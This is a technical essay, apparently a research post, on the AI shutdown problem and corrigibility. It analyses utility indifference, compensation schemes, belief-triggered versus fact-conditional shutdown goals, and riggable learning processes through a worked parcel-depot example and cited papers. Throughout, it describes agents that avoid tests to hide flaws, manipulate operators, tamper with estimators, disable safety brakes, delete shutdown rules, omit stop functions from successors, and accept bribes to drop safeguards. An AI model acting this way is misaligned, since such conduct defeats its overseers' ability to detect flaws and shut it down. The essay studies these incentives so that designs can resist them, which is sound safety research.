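The comparison with a failed change still has a drawback, because people may react to the failure. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* tries to compare worlds where people choose one goal with worlds where they choose the other, without letting the agent manage the news.

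In its example, people are equally likely to give an AI the goal *u* or the goal *v*, and the AI can influence their choice. The AI also holds a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can use the money to raise whichever goal people chose to a value of 1. Otherwise *u* stays at 0 and *v* at 0.5. The AI can arrange for people to choose *u* if and only if the ticket wins. Then *u* is worth 1 whenever people choose it, and if compensation brings *v* up to the same value, the AI's expected value is 1. Without compensation, the highest expected value it could get by forcing a choice is 0.55.

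Stratified indifference fixes each world's goal by what people would have chosen had the AI taken some default action, written ∅:

$$E_s(a)=P(I_u{=}1\mid\varnothing)\,\mathbb{E}_{\varnothing,u}(u\mid a)+P(I_v{=}1\mid\varnothing)\,\mathbb{E}_{\varnothing,v}(v\mid a)$$

Here *I_u* = 1 means that people choose *u*, and the subscripts mark the worlds in which they would have chosen *u* or *v* under the default. If the AI leaves the choice alone, the total is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325. If it ties the choice to the lottery, it invests in *u* when the ticket wins in a *v* world, which does not increase *v*. The second average then falls to 0.5 and the total to 0.3, so the AI leaves the choice alone.

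The method also makes the AI indifferent to what people actually choose. A commenter described an AI that tries to work out whether its operators are patient people who would never shut down an idle machine. Based on what it concludes, this AI sometimes ignores a real shutdown signal. Armstrong agreed.

With a belief trigger, the choice of default determines how much weight U_S gets. If the default is not to test, the trigger never fires under it, so U_S gets no weight. If the default is to run the certain test every morning, U_S gets a weight of 10% and applies in exactly the worlds with the bug, whatever the agent comes to believe. The designers have then tied the goal to the bug itself and given up the belief trigger.

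### Ruining the shutdown

History-based compensation still subtracts the agent's expected U_S. Arbital reports that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein argue against this subtraction. Their rule of thumb is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

Imagine that the depot's belts have brakes, which stop them safely when the agent shuts down. The brakes drag a little, and disconnecting them would add one parcel a day to the log. Without brakes, a shutdown wrecks the belts, which U_S rates at −1,000 instead of 20. After a positive result from the certain test, the agent values shutdown at

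$$\underbrace{20+(150-20)}_{\text{brakes connected}}=150 \qquad\qquad \underbrace{-1{,}000+(151+1{,}000)}_{\text{brakes disconnected}}=151$$

so it disconnects the brakes. The compensation rises from 130 to 1,151 and covers the whole cost of the wreck. The agent gains nothing from the wreck itself, and would have no reason to disconnect brakes that didn't drag. But it will accept any amount of damage to the shutdown for a single extra parcel.

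The designers could try to avoid this by leaving the recalculation out of the utility function and adjusting the function from outside as the situation changes. According to Arbital, the agent would then disapprove of its own future versions, because they would use a different compensation term. Armstrong had objected to a constantly adjusted utility function in the comments on his 2010 post, because other people could exploit its inconsistency to drain the agent's resources, and because the agent might decide to ignore certain information if that was the easiest way to achieve its current goals. If the trigger is a belief, ignoring information would bring back the problem that compensation was meant to solve.

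Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a partial repair, which is to make the term more stable by subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new reward. If the depot's term subtracts 99% of U_S, the agent keeps a 1% stake in a good shutdown. When the operators require the certain test, the agent expects 105.02 with the brakes connected and 105.00 without them, so it just barely keeps them. If the test is optional, however, this stake gives the agent a reason to prevent any shutdown, because it does better by disconnecting the brakes and not testing, which is worth 106.

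### Inflating the estimate

The compensation also depends on an estimate of what the agent would have got by carrying on, and the agent may be able to change that estimate. Say it can alter the module that produces the figure, at a cost of 5 parcels' worth of time, so that shutdown after a positive test counts as 400 instead of 150. Tampering and then running the certain test is worth

$$0.9\times100+0.1\times400-5=125$$

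against 105 for an ordinary day. If the altered module gives 400 whenever the trigger fires, the check that fires most often is worth 155. An agent that once avoided the test now has a reason to seek false alarms.

*Double indifference is better indifference* describes this incentive for an agent that expects people to change its goal. The compensation is the difference between the estimator's figures for the old goal and the new one, so the agent benefits if the first is high and the second is low. The post notes that the agent will have to rely on the altered estimator afterwards, so it can distort the estimator but won't wreck it completely. This restraint is weak in the depot, because the agent can limit its tampering to the figures that apply after a positive test and leave intact the ones it needs for sorting parcels.

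Tampering benefits the agent only if the trigger is likely enough to fire. With a button, the agent has to wait for somebody to press it or get somebody to do so, but with a belief trigger it can run a test. The trigger still fires at most 20% of the time, but this doesn't limit the gain, because the false estimate can be as large as the agent likes.

Designers can limit this exploit by capping the compensation. If they know that the log could never have shown more than 150, they can cap a shutdown's value at that amount. Tampering is then worth 100 with the certain test and 105 with the check that fires most often, so the agent gains nothing by it. But a cap that is right for an ordinary day is too low for an unusually busy one, so the agent will avoid testing on busy days.

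The agent can also raise the estimate by changing the facts it describes, without altering the estimator. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* considers people who try to press a shutdown button, find that it doesn't work, and resort to bombs. An indifferent AI acts to improve outcomes in the worlds where the button fails, so it has a reason to manipulate people beforehand into not using the bombs. In the depot, the compensation may depend on the random device that occasionally blocks the switch to U_S. A test is then worth 12 parcels less to the agent if the operators would cut the power after a blocked switch. If they require the test, the agent would give up as many as 12 parcels to make them complacent enough to leave the power on.

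### Who computes the estimate

Armstrong's original scheme requires somebody to sort possible worlds by their histories before calculating the compensation. He thought people were unlikely to manage this and that the AI would be much better at it. But he called leaving the sorting to the AI potentially dangerous, since the AI would be improving both itself and its view of the world. He hoped the rule for adjusting the utility function would be simple enough for people to check, even if the function itself was not.

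A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* argued that a real AI's calculation of utility is probably spread across the whole system, so there would be no separate piece of code to check or attach a filter to. Armstrong replied that whoever applies the filter needs to know very little about the utility function. This helps if the function is too complicated to understand, but not if it has no clear boundary. It would also be hard to stop the agent from tampering with an estimate that is spread throughout the system.

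Designers could put the estimator in a separate system that the agent cannot alter, but the agent could then exploit gaps in the estimator's data. If half the belts break and the estimator's data doesn't show it, the estimator will still value a shutdown after a positive test at 150, just as fixed compensation would. The agent then has a reason to test on bad days and to hide the broken belts, so managing the news is a problem again.

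Armstrong's double indifference leaves the estimator with the agent and compensates the agent when the estimator changes. Armstrong considers cancelling every effect of the change on the agent's prospects, but rejects this because a new estimator might be more accurate, and the agent should keep that benefit. The second compensation term therefore cancels only the effect on future compensation. When the agent changes its estimator, it loses the compensation it now expects to receive and gains the compensation it would have expected under the old one.

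In the depot, an agent that plans to tamper and run the certain test expects compensation of 0.1 × (400 − 20) = 38. Under the old estimator, it would have been 0.1 × (150 − 20) = 13. The second payment is therefore 13 − 38 = −25, which lowers the value of tampering from 125 to 100. Tampering then only loses the agent 5 parcels' worth of time.

Armstrong also shows that the second payment is always zero, and so unnecessary, when a series of estimators is "sequentially unbiased". Roughly, this means that under each estimator, the later estimates equal its own on average. Ordinary Bayesian learning satisfies this condition by conservation of expected evidence, so the agent can keep learning about parcels and bugs without any correction, but deliberately raising 150 to 400 violates it.

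In the follow-up post, *Example of double indifference*, the agent first has the option of replacing its estimator, and people then forcibly change its utility function. A real agent might make this order less clear by gradually feeding its estimator misleading data, so that there is no single replacement for the second compensation term to apply to. The sums in the formula might also fail to converge, though Armstrong says they converge if utilities are bounded and the number of possible changes is finite.

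### Indifference and sane bets

An agent can have none of these incentives and still make terrible bets. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* models the random device as a three-sided die. One side blocks the shutdown button, another presses it automatically, and the third, which nearly always comes up, lets the button work normally. The AI's utility function counts only the worlds in which the die interferes. Pushing the button has no effect in those worlds, so the AI has no reason to push it or protect it. But the AI will also bet as though whether the button is pressed had nothing to do with whether people want it pressed.

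In the depot, suppose the operators require the certain test and someone offers the agent a bet that adds 1 parcel if it is still running at closing time and takes away 100 if it isn't. On average the bet loses 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1 parcels. Under history-based compensation the agent accepts, because it values a shutdown as if it had carried on, in which case it would have won the bet. It still bets sensibly on whether there is a bug. Under conditional compensation it bets against the bug at any odds, because there is no bug if the trigger doesn't fire.

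*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. It considers an agent with a utility function U and an event P, such as shutdown, to which the agent should be indifferent, and sets two conditions:

- **Sane pure bets.** If actions A and B make P equally likely, and A has the higher expected U, the agent prefers A.
- **Weak indifference.** If A has the higher expected U given that P happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers A.

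The second condition expresses the idea that the agent shouldn't sacrifice any utility to change the probability of P. An agent cannot satisfy both conditions in every situation unless its preferences are circular.

The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland that exactly one of them will win. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is an eloquent pacifist, so the country he visits will probably surrender. He charges a small fee to carry a bet against the country he visits.

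| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

Suppose a courier is going to Northland with a bet on Northland. Northland will probably lose, so under sane pure bets the agent should bet on Southland instead. Under weak indifference, it should then send that bet to Southland, which avoids the fee whoever wins. But now Southland will probably lose, so under sane pure bets the agent should switch to a bet on Northland, and under weak indifference it should send the new bet to Northland, which returns it to its original choice.

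The proof works for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes. It assumes that both conditions hold in every possible decision problem, including ones in which the agent can both influence P and bet on it, so an agent that never meets such a problem may behave well. An agent that uses the construction in Soares and colleagues' paper satisfies the indifference condition and therefore makes insane bets. For example, it would take a bet that gains one paperclip if nobody presses the button and loses a million if somebody does. It would do so even if a sealed container hid the result until long after the button had stopped mattering.

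Some commenters questioned whether the conditions are desirable. One imagined an AI that can raise human intelligence either through careful studies or through a virus that also makes people love the AI. People almost certainly won't press the button in either case, and the virus works sooner, so the "sane pure bets" condition favours the virus. Another commenter pointed out that a shutdown can be evidence of low utility, so an agent might have good reason to treat it as bad news.

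With a belief trigger, firing is always evidence about the flaw, and history-based compensation violates weak indifference if U is the number of parcels the agent would log by carrying on. Suppose the certain test loses 10 parcels when it finds the bug, and the check that fires most often loses half a parcel when it doesn't fire. The certain test then gives 140 if the trigger fires and 100 if it doesn't, while the other check gives 125 and 99.5. Under weak indifference, the agent would choose the certain test, which is better in both cases, but it chooses the other check because the average is 104.6 rather than 104. This seems harmless, since the difference between 140 and 125 reflects how sure the agent is of the bug, and the agent is right to look at the average.

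The agent's bets are also sensible by this measure. The bet on still running at closing time is bad only if U counts the parcels actually logged, including on days when the agent shuts down. Designers could forbid bets on the agent's own shutdown, but many ordinary decisions amount to the same bet. For example, an agent that starts a job it can't safely abandon is betting that nothing will interrupt it.

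## What happens when the agent modifies itself or builds successors

All the agents discussed so far kept the rule that switches them to U_S, even when they gamed the extra utility attached to it. An agent that can rewrite its own software, or write software for other machines, could also leave the rule out of the new code. Soares and colleagues cover this case in their fourth requirement, that the agent build only helpers and successors that obey shutdown commands. They prove that their own construction fails this requirement.

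### Theorem 6

Their example is an agent starting a construction project. The agent will write the software for the heavy machinery, and it could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes a little extra programming. Write *a*\* for leaving the stop function out and *a*# for putting it in. As before, *v*_N is the U_N the agent expects if nobody presses the button. Let *v*_S be the U_S it expects if somebody does. Then

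$$\varepsilon = v_N(a^*)-v_N(a^\#)>0 \qquad\qquad \delta = v_S(a^\#)-v_S(a^*)>0$$

Theorem 6 states that the agent prefers *a*\*, however small ε is and however large δ is.

This follows because, by Theorem 4, the agent ranks its first actions by *v*_N alone. If nobody presses the button, leaving out the stop function gains the agent ε. If somebody presses it, the machines keep running and U_S falls by δ, but the compensation is *v*_N − *v*_S, so it rises by ε + δ. That increase offsets the loss of δ and leaves the agent ε ahead, the same gain as when nobody presses the button.

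The agent would include a stop function if doing so saved it time, but it won't give up anything to have one. As it acquires hardware, starts new processes and rewrites its own code, it will therefore lose its shutdown behaviour wherever keeping it is even slightly inconvenient.

Soares and colleagues think this is harder to fix than managing the news, because compensating the agent for damage to U_S seems central to how indifference works. They point out that a true U_N maximiser would also leave out the stop function, so the fourth requirement conflicts with the fifth, that the agent must maximise U_N until the button is pressed. Telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else wouldn't help, since it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Somebody has to decide how much time and effort the agent should put into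 preserving that behaviour.

The paper mentions that Armstrong's own version of indifference averts this failure, but doesn't show how. History-based compensation doesn't avert it, at least in the form Armstrong and O'Rourke later gave it. The depot agent that disconnected its brakes for one extra parcel was compensated this way.

### Four ways to lose a belief trigger

Soares and colleagues don't discuss belief triggers, but their argument applies even more strongly to them, because a belief trigger consists entirely of the agent's own software, while a button and its wiring are at least partly outside the agent. The depot agent with history-based compensation will make any edit to that software that adds even a fraction of a parcel to the log.

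The agent could delete the switching rule, which would save the time spent comparing its credence with the threshold. It could also raise the threshold from 50% to 99%. It would then need to make the comparison only after near-conclusive evidence, and an alarm from the spot check would no longer shut it down. The trigger could fire at most 10.1% of the time, down from a maximum of 20%.

Dropping the bug from its world model would be harder to notice. The agent needs to know that a full day logs 105 parcels on average, but not where the extra 5 come from. In the basic example, knowing about the bug never changes what the agent does, so forgetting it loses the agent nothing and frees memory. The agent would still keep the concept of a broken sensor, because checking for one was worth up to 3.5 parcels. So it forgets the flaws that matter only to its designers. After that, even a test that the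 operators require can't set off the trigger, because the agent no longer has a credence in the bug for the test to raise.

Finally, the agent could build a successor with the same rule, threshold and concept, but no diagnostic tools. An inspector comparing the two programs would find the trigger intact.

### Armstrong's filter

Armstrong was more hopeful in 2010. He called his adjustment to the utility function a filter, F, and noted that applying it a second time changes nothing. For example, with the depot's random device, the filter raises the value of shutdown from 20 to 105. Applying it again gives 105 − 105 + 105, which is still 105. Any utility function that F leaves unchanged is indifferent to the random event, so people could check a redesigned AI by testing whether F changes its new function. Armstrong thought that if F was centrally coded and easy to verify, the AI would find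 it hard to secretly adopt a function that failed this check.

He also thought it evident that an AI with a filtered function would replace it only with another filtered function, unless the filter became a disadvantage, for example because another agent had sworn to blow up any AI with such a function. But he added that this isn't automatically true. The AI might keep the filter and undermine it elsewhere, for instance by raising the utility of defecting in worlds where the random event never happens.

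A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* argued that a self-aware AI would realise that being blown up meant losing everything it could have gained later, and would change the value of being blown up accordingly. Armstrong replied that the AI would lose nothing, because it already assigned the explosion the same utility it expected from surviving. But he expected a self-improving AI to get rid of the constantly adjusted utility function he had objected to, because such an AI would move towards being a consistent utility maximiser.

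Even if the filter survives, a belief trigger may not. In Armstrong's scenario, explosives shut the AI down and it only has to leave them alone, whereas an agent with a belief trigger has to shut itself down. A utility function that gives every outcome a value of 105 passes the filter check but gives the agent no reason to shut down.

### Deleting the corrective reward

By 2017 Armstrong was less confident. Just after the theorem about their corrective reward, Armstrong and O'Rourke remark that the reward isn't stable, because an agent could delete it without changing its expected reward. The R′ it will earn after the switch cancels out, so the agent is indifferent to whether its later self pursues R′ well, badly or not at all.

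Their remedy is the slightly smaller subtraction that kept the depot's brakes connected:

$$C_\varepsilon(h)=V^*(R,h)-(1-\varepsilon)\,V(R',\pi_A,h)$$

This gives the agent a stake of ε in what its later self earns. They say only that this would make the corrective reward "more stable" and that the agent would likely still behave as their theorem describes.

We can calculate the added stability in the depot example. Suppose U_S rates a stopped depot at 20, as before, and a depot that keeps working after a positive test at −60, the operators' own figure. The operators require the certain test, and ε is 1%. With the rule in place, the agent expects 105.02, as it did with the brakes connected. If it deletes the rule and keeps working after a positive test, it expects 105 − 0.1 × 0.01 × 60 = 104.94. It will therefore give up as much as 0.08 parcels to keep the rule, but will delete the rule if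 doing so gains it more than that.

The rule survives an offer of one parcel only if ε is above 12.5%. But then every shutdown gives the agent a bonus of at least 2.5, and the check that fires most often becomes worth half a parcel, twice as much as the certain test. The designers can avoid this by subtracting 20 from every value in U_S, so that a proper shutdown counts as 0 and working on counts as −80. The agent is then indifferent to whether the trigger fires, but still prefers to shut down properly if it does. This works as long as a proper shutdown is always worth the same, which isn't true if, for example, some mornings leave more parcels in the log than others.

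### Carey's detour

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes the same weakness in machines that learn what a person values. In Carey's game, a risky path gives the person either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe path gives 1. Ten per cent of the time, the machine's reward function has a sign error that makes the risky path look best whatever the person says. Half of those games end in a loss of 50, which lowers the average across all games by 2.5, more than the person can win in any one game.

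A shutdown command that the machine is hard-coded to obey solves this. The person recommends the safe path and shuts the machine down if it takes the other one, which gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Carey then adds a detour around the place where the person can give the command, and compensates the machine for a shutdown with the value it would have expected from that place onwards. If the detour is slightly worse for the machine, it accepts the shutdown and the average stays at 0.9, but if the detour is even slightly better, the machine takes it and the average is negative again.

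Carey considers a small gain as realistic as a small loss, since the machine might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources. The detour can also represent the machine removing the actuators that carry out a shutdown. He concludes from this interpretation that this kind of compensation also fails to make a machine preserve its shutdown behaviour in subagents.

Carey considers giving the machine as much utility as it would get by taking the detour, but this leaves it exactly indifferent, so the theory often doesn't determine what it does. The machine could leave such choices to the person, but then it would defer to the person whenever shutdown was possible, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) has a simpler way to break ties: an agent modifies itself only if this strictly increases the value it expects. This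 rule would stop the depot agent from deleting its trigger when it expects to gain nothing, but not when it expects to gain even one parcel. Carey wants a small, verified shutdown module that the machine has "some small incentive" to keep, even if much of its other programming is wrong.

### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020) proves in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* that an agent with compensation can have an incentive to preserve its reward function, including the part that applies only after a shutdown. This seems to contradict everything above.

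His agent runs a simulated car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. An electric car always earns it 1. A petrol car earns it 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button after step 6. It can also build just nine petrol cars in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later. The agent predicts the consequences of its actions perfectly, so any bad behaviour comes from its incentives, not from mistakes.

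Without compensation, the agent lobbies for delay if lobbying has any effect. When one round of lobbying delays the press by two steps, it alternates between lobbying and building petrol cars, and people never press the button. Holtman's remedy is a one-off payment at the moment of the press:

$$f_c(x)=V(R_N,\,R_N x)-V(R_S,\,R_S x)$$

R_N and R_S are the rewards before and after the button press, and *x* is the state of the world apart from the agent's own reward function. The first term is the R_N that an agent with reward function R_N would earn starting from *x*, and the second is the R_S that an agent with reward function R_S would earn from there. With this added reward, the simulated agent builds petrol cars for six steps, people press the button, and it then builds electric cars, at every level of lobbying power shown.

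Holtman then lets the agent edit its reward function at step 3. The agent is indifferent to raising the reward for electric cars before the press from 1 to 1.5, because it would still build petrol cars. It refuses to raise the reward to 2 or more, because its later self might then build electric cars too early. It is also indifferent to changing the reward for petrol cars after the press from −2 to 0.5, but refuses to change it to 1 or more. So the agent protects its reward function only against edits that could change what it does.

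The agent can still be bribed to remove this protection. In another simulation, a creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the payment *f_c*. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, then lobbies to delay the button press. Holtman raises the bribe needed to just over 5,000 cars by adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. He warns that if the penalty is too high, the agent might put a lot of resources into guarding its reward function against giant meteorites, and would hand over two cars to anyone who threatened to alter the function, even if the threat wasn't very credible.

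### Why the results differ

Holtman attributes part of the difference to where Soares and colleagues put the utility function. In their model it is outside the world, as a "Platonic" entity that nothing can damage, so an agent has no reason to protect it. In Holtman's model it is part of the world, and the agent predicts what an edited successor would do and judges the result by the agent's own current reward function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls agents that judge the future this way "realistic", as opposed to "hedonistic" agents, which judge it by whatever utility function they will have then.

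The amount that the compensation subtracts matters as well as the function's location. Holtman subtracts what an agent with R_S intact would earn. If the real agent has tampered with R_S, its later self earns less than that, and the agent isn't compensated for the loss. Armstrong and O'Rourke subtract what the agent's own policy will earn, so any loss from tampering reduces the subtraction by the same amount. Arbital warns that, because of this cancellation, a self-modifying AI won't retain its shutdown function.

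The table applies this to the depot. The operators require the certain test, deleting the rule saves no time, and the agent judges each option by its current utility function.

| How the designers build in the rule | Rule kept | Rule deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Separate shutdown code, while the goal stays U_N | 92 | 105 |
| Goal switches to U_S, no compensation | 92 | 84 |
| Compensation subtracts what the agent will really get under U_S | 105 | 105 |
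| As above, but subtracts only 99% of it | 105.02 | 104.94 |
| Compensation subtracts what an intact agent would get under U_S | 105 | 97 |

If the shutdown code is separate from the agent's utility function, the agent will delete the code if it can. Arbital's answer is to have the utility function reward shutting down. Without compensation, this gives the agent an incentive worth 8 parcels to keep the rule, but the agent would also give up 13 parcels to avoid an optional test. Armstrong and O'Rourke's compensation removes both incentives, while Holtman's removes only the incentive to avoid the test.

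Holtman's method doesn't protect anything outside the reward function, though. If the agent damages the factory, the damage is part of *x*, so an intact agent would incur the loss too, and it cancels again. His simulations confirm this. The compensated agent won't give up a single car to prevent a fault that will later disable electric production, and it is indifferent to whether a second assembly line, run by a subagent, can be stopped. Soares and colleagues' example involved this kind of machinery, so Holtman agrees with them about it.

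To fix this, he adds a penalty of 10,000 for every step before the button press in which an agent with R_S could not earn at least 5. The penalty also counts in the imagined future used to calculate the compensation, so the agent can't avoid it by getting people to press the button.

| Choice in the simulation | No compensation | Compensation | Compensation and fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby to delay the press | Yes | No | No |
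| Give up one car to keep electric production working | Yes | No | Yes |
| Build a second line that can be stopped, or one that can't, at the same price | Stoppable | Either | Stoppable |

Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90% of the compensation, which resembles Armstrong and O'Rourke's adjustment. The agent then builds the stoppable line, but it also resumes a small amount of lobbying.

R_S counts only finished cars, so the fine gives the agent no reason to make sure it can stop a subagent that builds petrol engines. Holtman expects most advanced agents to want subagents they can stop anyway, because they can't be sure which tasks they will need done later, and he relies on this to argue that his design meets the fourth requirement. This argument seems weaker than the rest of his case, because a subagent that the agent can redirect for its own purposes won't necessarily stop when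 people want it to.

Comparing the real agent with an imaginary one also lets the real agent cheat in a new way, which Holtman found when he couldn't complete a proof. The agent can build a device that reads its stored reward function and sabotages electric production if that function is plain R_S. The real agent's function also contains R_N and the compensation, so the device never goes off. But it would go off for the imaginary agent with plain R_S, which would then earn less, and this raises the real agent's compensation. In the depot, a similar device that would wreck the belts and bring U_S down to −1,000 would raise the value of a shutdown after a positive test from 150 to 20 + 150 + 1,000 = 1,170. Holtman's revised formula gives the imaginary agents the same stored function as the real one, so the device would act the same way for all of them.

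He concludes that his design meets all five requirements under stated conditions, one of which is that nothing in the world can force or bribe the agent to change its reward function. Other papers still treat the problem as open. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* says that indifference techniques don't ensure that successors inherit corrigibility, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls stable indifference to correction an unsolved design problem. The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* needs an extension to cover newly created agents, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* leaves preserving safety measures out of scope.

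### Keeping a trigger that never fires

Holtman's proof that the agent protects R_S assumes that people might press the button. If they never will, R_S never applies, and the agent loses nothing by altering it. An agent with a belief trigger can itself prevent R_S from applying. Suppose deleting the rule saves time worth one parcel. If the operators require the certain test, an agent with Holtman's compensation expects 98 after deleting the rule and 105 after keeping it, so it keeps the rule. If the test is optional, the agent deletes the rule, skips the test and expects 106.

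Holtman's penalty for any change to the reward function would prevent this, because it applies whether or not the trigger fires. But it protects only the reward function. His model puts the rest of the agent's machinery outside the world, where nothing can alter it, and assumes that the agent correctly perceives whether anyone has pressed the button. He suggests that the same approach could cover more of the machinery. For a belief trigger, it would have to cover the world model, because the agent's credence takes the place of the button's sensor in the factory.

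Even that would not make a successor look for flaws. An agent could pass on its reward function, threshold and world model unchanged and leave out only the diagnostic tools. Its successor would still technically meet the fourth requirement, because it would shut down as soon as it believed the bug existed.

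## Tying the trigger to a fact instead of a belief

A belief trigger gives U_S no weight until the agent believes the flaw exists, so U_S doesn't influence an agent that avoids that belief. Designers can instead give the agent a fact-conditional goal, which depends on whether something is true, regardless of what the agent believes. Gillen (2025), in *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, proposes one of the form "pursue *g* if *g* is correctly specified, otherwise shut down", where *g* is the task as the designers wrote it down.

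People can have goals like this too. Gillen's example is someone who wants to obey God if God exists, and otherwise to maximise their own happiness. This person wants obedience for its own sake, not as a way of becoming happy. An agent could also want diamonds if all swans are white and knowledge if they aren't. This goal is odd, but it fits expected utility theory as long as the outcomes the agent ranks include whether all swans are white.

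### The depot with a fact-conditional goal

Suppose the depot's designers decide that a full day's work is worth nothing if the bug is there, whatever the log shows. Shutting down is worth 20 if the bug is there and nothing if it isn't.

| | Bug | No bug |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works all day | 0 | 100 |
| Agent shuts down | 20 | 0 |

If the agent works without testing, it expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. If it runs the certain test and shuts down when the result is positive, it expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. It will therefore give up as much as 2 units of utility to find out, whereas with an uncompensated belief trigger it would have given up as much as 13 to avoid finding out.

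Good's theorem applies again because the utility function is now fixed. The value of a day's work depends on whether the bug is present and on what the agent does, and a test changes only the agent's credence. With the belief trigger, a positive result contributed 2 to the agent's expected utility, and the same days without a test contributed 15. Now the figures are 2 and 0, so testing can't make the agent worse off. The amount by which the bug inflates the log also doesn't matter, since the agent would count the parcels as nothing even if the log showed 1,050.

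Because no compensation term cancels the agent's stake in a good shutdown, it also has a reason to keep its shutdown behaviour. Suppose deleting the shutdown rule and the test saves time worth one parcel. The agent then expects 0.9 × 101 = 90.9, which is less than the 92 it expects if it keeps them, so it keeps them. For the same reason, it won't disconnect the brakes that make a shutdown safe, and it will give a successor the diagnostic tools if their benefit outweighs what it gives up to provide them.

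The designers no longer choose a threshold directly. If the agent's credence in the bug is *q*, shutting down is worth 20*q* and working is worth 100(1 − *q*), so the agent shuts down only when *q* is above 83%. An alarm from one spot check raises the credence only to 50%, so a single spot check is worth nothing to the agent. A second independent alarm would raise it to 90%, and the agent would shut down. An agent that can run a second spot check after an alarm values the pair at 0.72, because it gives up 0.9 in expected value from working and gains 1.62 from shutting down.

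To lower the threshold, the designers have to change the payoffs. They could use the operators' figures, which were −60 for a full day with the bug, 100 for one without it, and 20 for shutdown in either case. The agent would then shut down when it thought the bug was more than 50% likely, and would give up as much as 8 for the certain test, as the operators would. But the designers would then have to estimate how much harm the bug does, as they did when they set a bonus for reporting it.

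### Facts the agent cannot change

All of this assumes that the agent can't affect whether the bug exists. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event X unriggable if its expected probability is the same whatever the agent plans to do. Formally, for every history *h* and any two policies π and π′,

$$I_X^{\pi}(h)=I_X^{\pi'}(h)$$

where each side is the probability of X given the history and the policy. The firing of a belief trigger is riggable, since the depot agent can move its probability anywhere between zero and 20% by choosing tests. The existence of the bug is unriggable if the agent can neither plant the bug nor repair it.

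An agent that can repair the bug would want to do so after a positive test, because a day without the bug is worth 100 and shutdown only 20. This is fine if the repair is genuine, but the agent might find a change that removes the bug as its designers defined it and leaves the log just as wrong. Designers can prevent this by making the trigger depend on a past fact, such as whether the bug was in the log at six this morning. The agent would then shut down even if it could have repaired the log properly.

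Unriggability isn't quite enough. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin toss determines whether it plays white or black, and it gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it gets rewarded if the other side wins. The probability that it ends up wanting white to win is one half with or without the swap, so the event is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

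Something similar could happen in the depot if the trigger depended on a test's printout instead of the agent's credence. If the bug had a 50% chance of being present, swapping the two possible printouts would leave the trigger's probability of firing at 50%, but the agent would shut down only when the bug was absent.

The stronger property is uninfluenceability. A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix which reward function is right, and the agent only finds out what those facts are. Write μ for a possible environment and *h* for a complete history. The probability that R is the right reward function must then have the form

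$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The agent's actions can change *h*, and so what it learns about μ, but they don't appear in P(R | μ).

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking carries a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either of them reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either. It is still influenceable, though, because when the parents would disagree, the career depends on whom the child asks and not on a prior fact alone. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor",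 the process is riggable, because the child can pick a career by choosing which parent to ask.

Riggable processes can make an agent take actions that are bad by every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 from asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a certain loss. Any riggable process leads to a certain loss under some relabelling of the reward functions.

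They also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that produces the same behaviour, if the set of possible environments is large enough. Uninfluenceability is therefore weaker protection than it sounds. The chess player's counterpart would make the same swap, because its reward functions are artificial mixtures chosen to make the equation hold. An uninfluenceable process keeps the agent from choosing its goal, but the designers still have to connect the facts to the right goals.

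The paper's experiments put the career question on a small grid. Money worth 10 to a banker lies one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lies one step south. The father is one step west, the mother is two steps east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked either parent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learns to take the money without asking, for a nominal value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's reward, it gets −0.1. An ordinary learning algorithm thus reproduces the depot agent's refusal to test over 1,000 training runs.

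When the agent knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it walks to the mother, hears the answer it expected, and walks back to the money. It gets 9.5 for this, compared with 9.9 for going directly. The comparison agent, whose goal is "whatever the mother would say", goes directly to the right square in both cases.

### What would have happened

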